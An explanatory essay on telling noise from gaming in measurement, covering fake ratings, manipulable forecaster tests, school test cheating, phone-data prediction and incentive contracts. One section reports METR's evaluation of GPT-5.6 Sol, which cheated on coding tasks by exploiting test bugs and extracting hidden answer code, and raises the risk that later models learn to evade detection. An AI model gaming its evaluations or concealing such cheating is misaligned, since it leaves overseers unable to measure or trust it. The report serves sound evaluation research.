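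Any rule must give identical pages the same estimate, so it will be wrong by at least 0.13 about one of the restaurants. With plenty of ratings, the median is never wrong by more than this. Collecting more ratings cannot lower this minimum error, because the adversary can keep the pages identical however many ratings there are. If the site cut the share of fake ratings from 5% to 1%, for instance by checking that reviewers had eaten at the restaurant, the minimum error would drop from 0.13 to about 0.025.

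### Forecasters who know nothing

The 5% limit makes a useful guarantee possible. Economists have also studied an evaluator who assumes much less. She wants to find out whether a forecaster understands the weather, but makes no assumption about how the weather works. He announces a chance of rain each day, and she passes or fails him on his record. He games the test if he passes while knowing nothing about rain.

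A very weak test would compare a forecaster's average forecast with the share of days on which it rained. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how to pass it. The forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the first day. After that he announces 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

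Calibration is a stricter test. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he announced 30%, and likewise for every other number he uses. No predictable method can guarantee this, because it might rain whenever the method gives 50% or less and stay dry whenever it gives more, which would put the forecasts at least 50 points out every day. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), prove that a forecaster who chooses his numbers partly at random can become calibrated whatever the weather. Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) reports that many journals rejected the paper, saying that the result "cannot be true", and that it therefore appeared seven years after the technical report.

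Later results cover many tests besides calibration. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considers tests that end after a fixed number of days and do not reject a forecaster who announces the true chances. He shows that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the result to tests with no time limit, as long as each verdict depends only on the weather and forecasts so far.

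### The minimax argument

These proofs use a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the weather and wins if the forecaster fails. The argument has four steps.

1. The test passes the truth. Whatever the true chances of rain are, a forecaster who announces them passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%.
2. Nature gains nothing by randomizing. If Nature draws the weather from a lottery, that lottery implies a definite chance of rain each day, given the weather so far. A forecaster who knew the lottery could announce these chances and pass with a probability of 95%, by the first step.
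3. The game has a limited number of days, and the forecaster rounds his forecasts, so each side has finitely many strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies. If a player could secure a certain result against every lottery he knew his opponent was using, he has a single lottery of his own that secures it against all of them.
4. The ignorant forecaster therefore has one random way of choosing forecasts that passes with a probability of 95%, whatever the weather. He can derive it from the test alone.

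The third step is surprising because it goes from having a reply to each strategy to having one reply that works against all of them. Hart stresses that this kind of inference is generally false and holds here only because there are finitely many strategies and the players can randomize. For tests without a time limit, Olszewski and Sandroni use a more general version of the theorem, which lets the ignorant forecaster bring his chance of passing as close to 95% as he likes.

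For calibration, Hart also shows that after N³ days the forecaster can guarantee an expected gap of at most 1/N between forecasts and frequencies, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of ten percentage points. A forecaster who knew the probabilities Nature was using could round each one to one of ten values, with an error of at most five points. If he used each value about 100 times, random variation would add about five more. The minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities can guarantee the same gap.

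Olszewski and Sandroni prove that raising the fine for failure, by any amount, does not help the evaluator screen out an ignorant forecaster. Suppose she pays a fee for the forecasts and fines the forecaster $10,000 if he fails. An expert who fails 5% of the time will want a fee of at least $500. The ignorant forecaster can also keep his expected fine to about $500, even in the worst case, so a fee slightly above this attracts both.

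### Ways to expose an ignorant forecaster

The second step fails if the evaluator can rule out enough theories in advance. Suppose she knows that the daily chance of rain is either always 20% or always 80%. A month of weather will almost certainly show which is right, so an ignorant forecaster who must name one at the start passes only about half the time. Nature could still choose between the two by tossing a coin, but the forecaster could no longer respond by announcing the mixture, because the evaluator accepts only the two pure theories.

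In this example, the evaluator could have learned the answer from the weather without any expert. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, construct a more useful test, which excludes only theories whose forecasts stay close to 50% too often. The remaining theories are so varied that she could not find the right one from the data, yet no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. But she will reject a true theory if it is one of those she excluded. Restrictions generally do not work if they allow every mixture of the permitted theories. For example, assuming that the order of wet and dry days carries no information is not enough.

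The evaluator can also try to prevent manipulation by demanding a complete theory before the first day, including what the forecaster would say after weather that never occurs. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) describes a test of this kind that accepts the truth with high probability and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing, though it may take a very long time to work. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that, for any number of days chosen in advance, an ignorant forecaster can probably avoid rejection for that long under any test that accepts the truth. An evaluator who has to decide within ten years therefore gains no guarantee from asking for the complete theory.

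Keeping the test secret only partly prevents manipulation. If the forecaster knows the probability that the evaluator will pick each test, he can treat the lottery as a single test and pass it in the usual way. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if he does not know these probabilities, no single strategy guarantees that he will pass every test she might use.

An ignorant forecaster may also be unable to do the calculations. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a simple test, devised by Fortnow and Vohra, that such a forecaster can pass only if he can factor large numbers, a problem with no known fast solution. Even for ten days of forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%, the general argument involves a choice among 11^1023 strategies. But the calibration test can still be manipulated, because several simple procedures for passing it are known.

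Comparing rival experts is often the most practical remedy. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. Ann always forecasts a 50% chance of rain, while Bea forecasts 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. Ann is perfectly calibrated and Bea is not, since it always rains when she says 90%. But Bea gives each day's actual weather a probability of 0.9, compared with Ann's 0.5. After ten days, the observed weather is (0.9/0.5)^10, or about 357, times as likely under Bea's forecasts as under Ann's.

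Foster and Vohra report that a test by Al-Najjar and Weinstein can distinguish an informed expert from an uninformed one within a fixed time, without any assumption about the true process. According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), the test identifies the informed expert unless the two make similar forecasts, in which case the choice matters little. The test uses the informed expert's forecasts, which the uninformed expert does not know beforehand. If none of the forecasters is informed, however, the test no longer protects against manipulation, since several uninformed forecasters can each pass a test meant to pick out the one who knows the truth.

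Payment can also sometimes separate experts from charlatans. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcome. An expert who can gather information finds the contract more attractive in exactly the cases where he would otherwise be most reluctant to sign, so the evaluator can design it to attract experts and deter charlatans.

It is also unclear how much the evaluator needs to know about the forecaster. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* objects that research on these tests does not specify how the evaluator benefits from learning whether the forecaster is informed. A farmer who uses forecasts to decide when to harvest, for example, may only need them to be better than his own guesses.

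### Pay when some actions are unknown

An employer who pays for output is in a better position, because she can measure what she wants even if she does not know how her worker produces it. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, models an employer who knows some of the actions open to a worker but suspects there are others. She judges each contract by the least it could earn her across all possible unknown actions. Both sides are indifferent to risk, and the worker's pay cannot fall below zero. Carroll finds that the best contract is linear, meaning that it pays the worker a fixed share of output.

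Suppose the employer knows of one method the worker could use, which produces output worth either 50 or 150 with equal probability and costs him 25 in effort. If she pays him half of the output, this method earns him 50 on average, or 25 after subtracting the cost of his effort. He will use another method only if it leaves him with at least as much, so his average pay will be at least 25 whichever method he uses. The employer keeps the other half of the output, so she also gets at least 25 on average.

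A bonus of 100 for producing 150 would cost her the same under the known method and leave the worker equally well off. But he might also have an effortless gamble that produces 150 slightly more than a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. He would prefer this gamble because it earns him a little over 25 on average without effort. Average output would then fall to about 37.5, leaving the employer with about 12.5. Even the best bonus for producing 150 guarantees her only about 13.

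If the known method has average output y and costs the worker c, a share b guarantees the employer

(1 − b) × (y − c/b)

The second factor is the lowest average output that could leave the worker as well off as the known method does. The guarantee is highest when b = √(c/y), which is one half in this example. If the worker's share is smaller, the employer keeps more of each unit, but the worker gains so little from the known method that he may switch to something much less productive.

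Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels also arrived at linear pay, but the only hidden options they gave the worker were fair gambles, whereas Carroll allowed any kind of shortcut. Other assumptions can change the answer. An employer who chooses at random between two linear contracts can guarantee herself more than any single contract would, and if the worker has to search for good projects, paying him only after he passes a milestone may be better.

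All these guarantees require the employer to observe output correctly. Linear pay protects her against unproductive work, but not against a worker who falsifies the measure. If he could record sales that never took place, paying him half of recorded sales would no longer limit her losses, because she would owe him a share of revenue she never received.

### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

Worst-case rules waste information when most agents are honest or have limited resources. With 100 genuine ratings and no fakes, using the median instead of the mean loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the ratings. Fakes may also do less harm than in the worst case. If half of them are 10s from the restaurant's friends and the other half are 1s from its rivals, the mean is only 0.025 too low.

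Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, found a similar conflict in experiments on peer grading. In some large courses, students grade one another's work, and teachers need a way to assess how well they do it. Peer prediction compares the grades each student gives with those given by other students, without using a correct answer. Its designers have mostly focused on discouraging strategic reports.

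Burrell and Schoenebeck used simulated classes and real grading data from four semesters. Most of the standard methods measured poorly how well students graded, and those that measured it best were highly vulnerable to strategic reports. They argue that a method can give students good incentives on average and still treat them unfairly. For example, a student who deserves a B should not face an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F.

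Some of the methods improved in both respects when Burrell and Schoenebeck added a statistical model of how students grade. In the experiments, a method's theoretical guarantees against strategic reports did not reliably predict how well it resisted them. Both findings are reasons not to choose a method for its guarantee alone, at least where past data can support a realistic model.

Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that an evaluator rarely has such data before a rule is in use, because the rule itself can change how agents behave, as Goodhart warned. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example in which the earlier data show no sign of the problem. The evaluator's measure is her goal plus an error X, and an agent pursues its own goal multiplied by X. If X is positive as often as negative, this strategy does not help the agent on average. But once the evaluator selects cases with high scores,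 she selects for high values of X, and in these cases the strategy advances the agent's goal.

Economists distinguish between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where the evidence is too vague to support any odds. An evaluator with a new rule faces something closer to uncertainty, but judging options by their worst case is the most pessimistic response to it. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that their ignorant forecaster judges contracts this way, and they describe this assumption as extreme, not realistic.

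The amount of data can matter more than how suspicious the evaluator is. With 10,000 ratings, the median is almost as accurate as the mean if there are no fakes, and it avoids a large error if there are. It has the lower average squared error if she thinks there is at least a 1% chance that 5% of the ratings are fake 10s. With 100 ratings, the mean has the lower average squared error even if she is certain that 5% are fake 10s.

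She also needs evidence for the limit, but this is easier to find than evidence of who will cheat and by how much. A site that checks receipts for a sample of its reviews can estimate the share of fakes without knowing anything about the people who post them. But it has to keep checking, because the share may grow as ratings become more valuable. If fakes make up 20% of the ratings instead of the assumed 5%, the median can be wrong by 0.64 instead of 0.13.

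## Telling noise from gaming in data

An evaluator can rarely tell from a single set of scores whether the errors come from luck or gaming. In the model of hidden gaming ability, for instance, scores at the fixed point could look exactly like scores with ordinary noise. The evaluator can learn more by comparing scores across occasions, tests or stakes, checking what happens around a bar, and looking at individual answers, because the models predict different results for these checks.

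| Comparison | Noise | Chosen risk | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test again, same stakes | Extreme scores move back toward the average | The same, if agents gamble afresh | Inflated scores stay high if the same agents keep manipulating |
| Second test with nothing at stake | Same average | Same average, less spread | Lower average |
| Higher stakes on the same test | No change | More spread if only top scores pay, same average | Higher average, and more spread if gaming ability varies |
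| Scores around a bar | No break | Fewer scores just below the bar, more far below and at or above it | A gap below the bar and a pile on it |
| Individual answers | Errors unrelated between agents | More guesses, fewer blanks | Sometimes the same unlikely answers from many agents |

Honest improvement complicates several of these comparisons, because agents who work harder when the stakes rise also raise their average. American schools are a well-studied case. Many states began to reward and punish schools based on their test scores, while pupils kept taking other tests with no stakes.

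### How much of a school's progress is luck?

California spent nearly $700 million on financial incentives for schools in 2001, and teachers in the schools that improved most could earn bonuses of up to $25,000. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) examined how much luck affects the scores used to decide such rewards. They used results from North Carolina, and explain in a companion paper that they had data on nearly 300,000 pupils there in grades three to five.

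Their main test is whether changes in a school's average score tend to reverse the following year. Suppose the average is a constant plus luck, n, which is independent from year to year. Two successive changes in the average are n₂ − n₁ and n₃ − n₂. Each has a variance of 2var(n), and their covariance is −var(n), because n₂ raises the first change and lowers the second. The correlation is therefore −0.5. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the next, the correlation would be zero.

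For fourth-grade maths, the correlation between one year's change in a school's average score and the next year's change was −0.37. It would be −0.5 if all the variance in annual changes were transitory, so Kane and Staiger conclude that 74% of it was. Some states instead judged schools by how much their pupils had gained since the previous year, which is fairer to schools whose pupils start with low scores, but 90% of the variance in annual changes in that measure was transitory.

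The level of a school's scores was much more stable. Scores one year apart had a correlation of 0.77, which fell by about 10% with each further year. If the lasting part of a score fades at this rate, it alone would give a correlation of 0.9 after one year. Kane and Staiger attribute the 0.13 difference to transitory factors, which would make up about 13% of the variance in levels. Much of the remaining 87% may reflect the pupils' backgrounds rather than the teaching.

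School size also helps distinguish noise from gaming, since luck averages out over more pupils. Average gains in maths were about the same in the smallest and largest tenths of North Carolina's elementary schools, but the gains varied over four times as much among the smallest. Between 1997 and 2000, 28% of the smallest schools made the state's annual list of the 25 most improved at least once, compared with 1% of the largest. Small schools were also more likely to do badly enough for the state to send in an assistance team. Manipulation would not easily explain both extremes, because it only pushes scores up.

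However, gaming can also cause transitory changes. If a teacher alters her pupils' answers one spring and then retires, the school's average rises and falls back just as it would after a lucky year. And a school that coaches its pupils equally hard every year will look like one that teaches well, because both schools' results will hold up on a retest. The 74% is the share of the change that faded, and gaming may account for some of it.

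### A second test with nothing at stake

A low-stakes test can expose gaming that a retest misses, but the evaluator has to allow for luck first. Suppose applicants for a job average 60 on a test, those hired average 80, and the shrinkage factor k is 0.8. If the firm tests its new employees again when nothing depends on the result, their average should fall to 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76 because of luck alone. If it falls to 71, something else must explain the extra five-point drop, possibly coaching that has worn off.

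For American schools, the usual low-stakes comparison is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the country. Kane and Staiger cite Koretz and Barron's finding that between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade maths scores in Kentucky rose four times as much on the state's high-stakes test as on the NAEP. Scores in Texas also rose much more on the state test, but gains in North Carolina were similar on both tests.

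Chicago shows the same pattern as Kentucky. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, maths scores on the city's high-stakes test had been flat or falling until 1996. By 2000 they were about 0.3 standard deviations above their earlier trend, and reading scores were about 0.2 above theirs. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found no comparable gains on a low-stakes state exam and attributed the rise largely to test-specific skills and pupils' greater effort.

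Test-specific skills can be narrow. When New Jersey tested pupils on adding decimals, 86% passed with the numbers set out one above the other, but only 46% passed when the same kind of sum ran across the page. A teacher who drills the vertical layout can raise scores on a test that uses it without teaching pupils much about decimals.

A gap between results on two tests can have causes other than gaming. The tests may cover different skills, as Kentucky's test and the NAEP partly did. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing is at stake, in which case the low-stakes score understates what they know. Low-stakes results can be distorted in other ways too. Between 1992 and 2000, North Carolina raised the share of sampled pupils it excluded from the NAEP by ten percentage points, more than any other state. Kane and Staiger calculate that the exclusions could have added at most 0.25 standard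 deviations to its scores, while its eighth-grade maths scores rose 0.42 standard deviations more than the national average. The exclusions might therefore explain more than half of this relative improvement, but not all of it.

Some of the progress under high-stakes testing is real. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a committee's review of research on incentive programmes for schools. The review found an average improvement of 0.08 standard deviations on the NAEP, which would move a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile.

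Correlations between high- and low-stakes scores are harder to interpret than differences between their averages. A study by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found a correlation of 0.88 between Chicago schools' scores on the two kinds of test, but −0.02 between their year-to-year gains. The figures were 0.77 and 0.17 in Virginia, and 0.96 and 0.71 in Florida.

Noise could produce the low correlations between gains even if schools did not game the high-stakes tests. If only 26% of the variance in annual changes is lasting, as in North Carolina's fourth-grade maths, and luck on the two tests is independent, gains on two ungamed tests of the same skill would have a correlation of only 0.26. The correlation would be higher if the same pupils took both tests, because some of the luck would then be common to both. A high correlation does not rule out gaming, because coaching that added ten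 points at every school would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Changing the stakes or the rule

The evaluator can keep the test the same and change only the stakes, so that differences in content don't affect the comparison. Suppose the hiring firm raises the value of a point from $40 to $80. With the coaching costs used earlier, the average score rises by 2.5 points and the advantage of applicants with good access to coaching doubles, but neither would change if the errors in scores were only luck.

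If the firm could test the same applicants at both stakes, it could correct each applicant's score by doubling the lower-stakes score and subtracting the higher-stakes one. Someone with a quality of 70 and good access to coaching would score 74 at the lower stakes and 78 at the higher, giving a corrected score of 2 × 74 − 78 = 70. But the correction also magnifies luck, so a standard deviation of six points on each test becomes about 13 in the corrected score. It would also stop working once applicants knew about it, since they would gain by doing badly on the higher-stakes test.

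Evidence from real changes in stakes is harder to interpret. North Carolina began paying bonuses to teachers and schools in 1997, yet maths scores rose no faster between 1996 and 1999 than between 1993 and 1996. This suggests that the bonuses produced little extra gaming or learning, although scores might have risen more slowly without them. If scores had risen faster, the data could not have shown whether teachers were working harder or coaching more.

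Where and how people respond can be more revealing than the size of the response. In the early 1990s, Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, and teachers in each grade shifted time to the tested subject. Jacob found that Chicago's teachers placed more children in special education, held more children back a year and spent less time on low-stakes subjects. No model of random noise predicts these patterns, but they don't show that the whole response was gaming, since some of the children may have needed the extra help and pupils presumably learned something in the added science lessons.

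A change in stakes can also help separate manipulation from chosen risk. In the laboratory contest described earlier, concentrating the prizes at the top spread out the students' scores, but their average could not rise above the limit. The comparison requires a fixed scale, because rescaling the scores every year to have the same average removes the rise that would have revealed manipulation.

### A pile of scores on the bar

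Suppose the firm's passing score is 73, and past experience leads it to expect about 200 applicants on each score near there. Instead it finds 50 on each of 70, 71 and 72, and 650 on 73. Random noise would not concentrate applicants on exactly the passing score, so about 450 people seem to have gained up to three points to reach it. The firm still doesn't know which of the 650 they are, or whether they raised their own scores or had help from a lenient marker, as pupils in New York did.

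Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide which households could receive social benefits. A study by Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned the formula, the scores showed a sharp break exactly at the eligibility limit. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who cite the study, report that the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. The timing of the break rules out explanations that would have applied equally before the officials knew the formula.

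A smooth distribution is weaker evidence, because agents who game the measure may misjudge the bar, and a salary that rises evenly with the score gives nobody a reason to stop at any particular point. Retakes can also reduce the number of scores below a bar without any gaming. If applicants who score below 73 can retake the test and the firm records only their latest result, too few scores will fall below 73, but the extra passes will be spread over the scores above it instead of piling up at 73.

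### Improbable answers

Individual answers can reveal manipulation that total scores don't show. A teacher who alters her pupils' answer sheets after the test may fill in the same run of correct answers for many of them. Suppose each pupil has a 40% chance of getting each of six hard questions right, independently of the others. The chance that a given pupil gets all six right is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. In a class of 25, one such pupil would be unusual, and ten would be extremely unlikely by chance.

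Suspicious answers could still have an innocent explanation, such as a teacher who had covered a topic particularly well. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) therefore looked for Chicago classrooms that had both suspicious answers and an unexpected jump in scores followed by a decline. The decline matters because real learning should mostly last into the next year, whereas pupils learn nothing from having their answers altered. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, they used scores from the Iowa Test, a standardised test, for pupils in grades three to seven.

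Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. They also found that the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, which would not happen if the suspicious results were coincidental. In a follow-up study, classrooms flagged for cheating took a closely monitored retest, and their scores fell sharply. Classrooms with large gains but ordinary answers kept their gains. The retest worked because the monitoring stopped the cheating; without it, the same teachers might have cheated again.

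The method gives a minimum estimate of cheating because it detects only cheating that leaves a pattern. A teacher who changes a few scattered answers or practises leaked questions in class may go undetected. The method can also flag honest teachers. Suppose 4.5% of classrooms cheat, and the method flags half of these and 1% of the honest ones. About 30% of the flagged classrooms would then be honest, so a school district would need more evidence before it punished anyone.

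Chicago's scores thus reflected cheating and coaching on test-specific skills, and they must also have reflected luck, because a class average depends on who happens to be in the class. Which error matters most depends on how many classes the evaluator combines. Suppose coaching adds 0.3 standard deviations to every pupil's score. In a class of 25, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.28 standard deviations from one year to the next, so nobody could detect the coaching from one class. Averaged over 1,000 classes, the chance movement shrinks to less than 0.01 and the coaching is obvious. Luck would therefore heavily influence a single teacher's bonus, but gaming would matter much more for a claim about the whole city's progress.

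### Paying people to manipulate

School researchers had to rely on changes in stakes that others had made, but in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) randomised the stakes in the Kenyan field experiment mentioned earlier. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones, much like the apps that Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets credit. One fraudster gamed a lender by studying its decisions with 30 SIM cards, working out the formula and taking $30,000 in a day.

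In some weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, the researchers paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They assumed that the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the change, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, so that

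change in behaviour = reward per action / cost parameter

The estimated parameter was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls, with rewards in cents, so a reward of one cent per action should add about 29 texts a week but only two calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as those at the 10th, and people differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate on average.

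The researchers then built two kinds of formula to predict characteristics such as income from phone use, and paid participants according to the predictions. The standard formula used the behaviours that had been the best predictors in the weeks without incentives. The robust formula also allowed for how people would respond to it. For income, it cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

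Participants sometimes knew only that they would earn more if the app classified them as, say, a high earner, and sometimes also saw the formula. The table gives the typical payment error across all the characteristics. The average payment was a little under $4.

| | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error without manipulation | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
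| Actual error, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Error the model predicted after disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The robust formula's error after disclosure was 9.3% higher than the secret standard formula's. For income alone, the robust formula also did better than the standard one after disclosure, but the difference was about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so the case for the robust formula depends on the pooled results.

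These payments also contained both kinds of error. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to game it, so most of the error existed before disclosure. Disclosing the standard formula caused about a third of its later squared error, and the robust formula avoided about three-fifths of that increase.

The model also overestimated the damage to the standard formula, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The uneven responses described earlier may explain the difference. An evaluator who relied on the predicted errors alone would have expected the robust formula to save her $3.76, when it actually saved 51 cents.

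Few evaluators can afford to pay people to manipulate a measure before using it. In the 2020 version of the paper, Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 177 people, from researchers with PhDs to online workers, to predict how people would respond. The manipulation costs implied by these predictions were too low, but correlated at 0.75 with the experimental estimates. An evaluator could at least use such a survey to identify which behaviours to trust less.

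### Three estimates from the same runs

An evaluator who catches gaming still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks.

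METR counts a run as cheating if the system exploits bugs in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how METR treats the cheating runs.

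| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes about honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The system would have failed every task on which it cheated |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well on those runs as on similar ones where it did not cheat |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | It would have solved every task on which it cheated |

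Suppose a system attempts a 20-hour task ten times, with three honest successes, two honest failures and five attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if METR discards those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. So the task lies beyond the system's time horizon under the first treatment and within it under the other two. More runs would make each of these rates more precise but would not show which treatment was right.

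The choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If she needs a system that completes work within the rules, cheating is a failure, whatever the system could have done honestly. If she is worried about what it could achieve by any means, finding an exploit may be evidence of ability. Discarding runs with cheating is reliable only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the system finds a task. It also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

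METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge that the system was not far ahead of its rivals. Removing the exploits and rerunning the same tasks would be a more direct test. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a system cheats, so varying these could provide further evidence.

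METR found it reassuring that the system cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. It warned that a sharp fall in such behaviour in later models could be more concerning, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The Chicago method has the same limitation, because fewer suspicious answer sheets could mean either that teachers had stopped cheating or that they had become more careful.

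## Choosing between a noisy measure and a misaligned one

An evaluator often has to choose between a noisy measure of everything she wants and a more precise measure of part of it. A headteacher, for example, could pay teachers according to her own impression of their work, which covers the whole job but depends on which lessons she happens to see. Or she could pay them according to their pupils' test results, which are more precise but leave out much of what teachers do. Here agents produce quality through their effort, so a reward can change what they work on as well as how hard they work.

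### The informativeness principle

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) sets out the classic rule for choosing measures, known as the informativeness principle. An employer who cannot see how hard an employee works should make pay depend on an additional measure if, and only if, it adds information about the employee's effort to what the existing measures reveal. For example, if a salesperson's results depend on effort and local demand, pay should also depend on demand in neighbouring towns. The salesperson cannot influence that demand, but it helps to show whether poor sales were due to bad luck.

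Better information is valuable here because most people dislike risky pay. The less an employee's pay depends on luck, the less the employer has to add to compensate him for the risk. But a more precise measure can also weaken the incentive to work. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *Does improved information improve incentives?*, study employees whose pay cannot fall below zero and who earn nothing until output passes a threshold. If hard work alone brings in 90 sales and the bonus starts at 100, an employee has a reason to work hard only if luck might add the other ten, and a more precise measure can make that less likely.

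The principle is about inferring how much effort an agent has made. An agent with several tasks also decides how to divide his effort, and a measure can be very informative about one task while encouraging him to neglect the others.

### Agents with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop activities that encourage curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed salary.

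Holmström and Milgrom's model can justify a fixed payment even when good measures are available. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and wants the work finished carefully and on time. She can measure delays but not how careful the work is. The builder takes enough pride in his work to give it some attention without a bonus, and he doesn't mind how he divides that attention between speed and care. If she adds a bonus for punctuality, only the time he spends on speed earns him extra money, so he puts all his attention into speed. Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without care, the best linear contract has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

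This extreme result depends on the builder treating the two kinds of attention as perfect substitutes. Another solution is to split up the tasks. Holmström and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure.

They also cite studies finding that electronics firms were more likely to use their own sales staff than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits their theory, in which employees have weaker incentives and so less reason to neglect unmeasured work such as building goodwill. But it does not show directly that stronger incentives would have caused such neglect.

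### Alignment and precision

A simple formula shows how to compare noise with misalignment, the degree to which the actions that raise the score differ from those that raise quality. Let e be the list of an agent's efforts on each task, f the amounts that a unit of each effort adds to quality, and g the amounts that it adds to the score. Then

quality = f·e and score = g·e + noise

where f·e means f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ if there are two tasks. The error in the score is therefore (g − f)·e plus noise. Effort costs the agent |e|²/2, half the sum of the squared efforts. His pay is a constant plus b times his score, and the risk in it is as bad for him as losing ½ × r × b² × var(noise), where r is his risk aversion.

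An extra unit of effort on a task earns the agent b times that task's entry in g, and its marginal cost equals the effort he already makes there. He therefore chooses e = b × g. Quality is then b(f·g) and the cost of effort is b²|g|²/2. The employer has to compensate him for both effort and risk, so she gains

b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + r var(noise))

This is highest when

b = f·g / (|g|² + r var(noise))

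and the measure is then worth

value = (f·g)² / (2(|g|² + r var(noise)))

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, traces this result to a 1994 paper by Feltham and Xie. George Baker had analysed a related problem in 1992, and Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by the two characteristics in the title. Budde shows that the value is the product of three terms:

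value = |f|²/2 × alignment × precision

The first term is what the employer would gain if she could observe quality exactly. Alignment is (f·g)²/(|f|²|g|²), the squared cosine of the angle between f and g. It equals one if the score rewards the tasks in the right proportions and zero if higher scores add nothing to quality. Precision is |g|²/(|g|² + r var(noise)).

Suppose two tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1). The employer can use an exact measure of the first task alone, with g = (1, 0), or a noisy measure of both, with g = (1, 1).

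| Measure | r var(noise) | Alignment | Precision | Best weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both tasks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both tasks | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both tasks | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The noisy measure is better as long as r var(noise) is below 2. Above that, the employer does better to reward only the first task and accept that the agent will make no extra effort on the second. Averaging four independent readings of the noisy measure cuts r var(noise) from 4 to 1 and doubles the value to 0.67, while repeating the exact but misaligned measure gains her nothing. Noise also stops mattering if the agent is indifferent to risk, but the loss from misalignment stays the same.

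### Why a good predictor can be a poor target

Past data can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong measure. Suppose that, before anyone rewards them, teachers habitually split their effort equally between tested and untested work, but some work harder than others. A teacher who puts effort h into each has a quality of 2h and scores h on a test that measures the tested work exactly. The test therefore predicts quality perfectly, while the noisy measure of both tasks does not.

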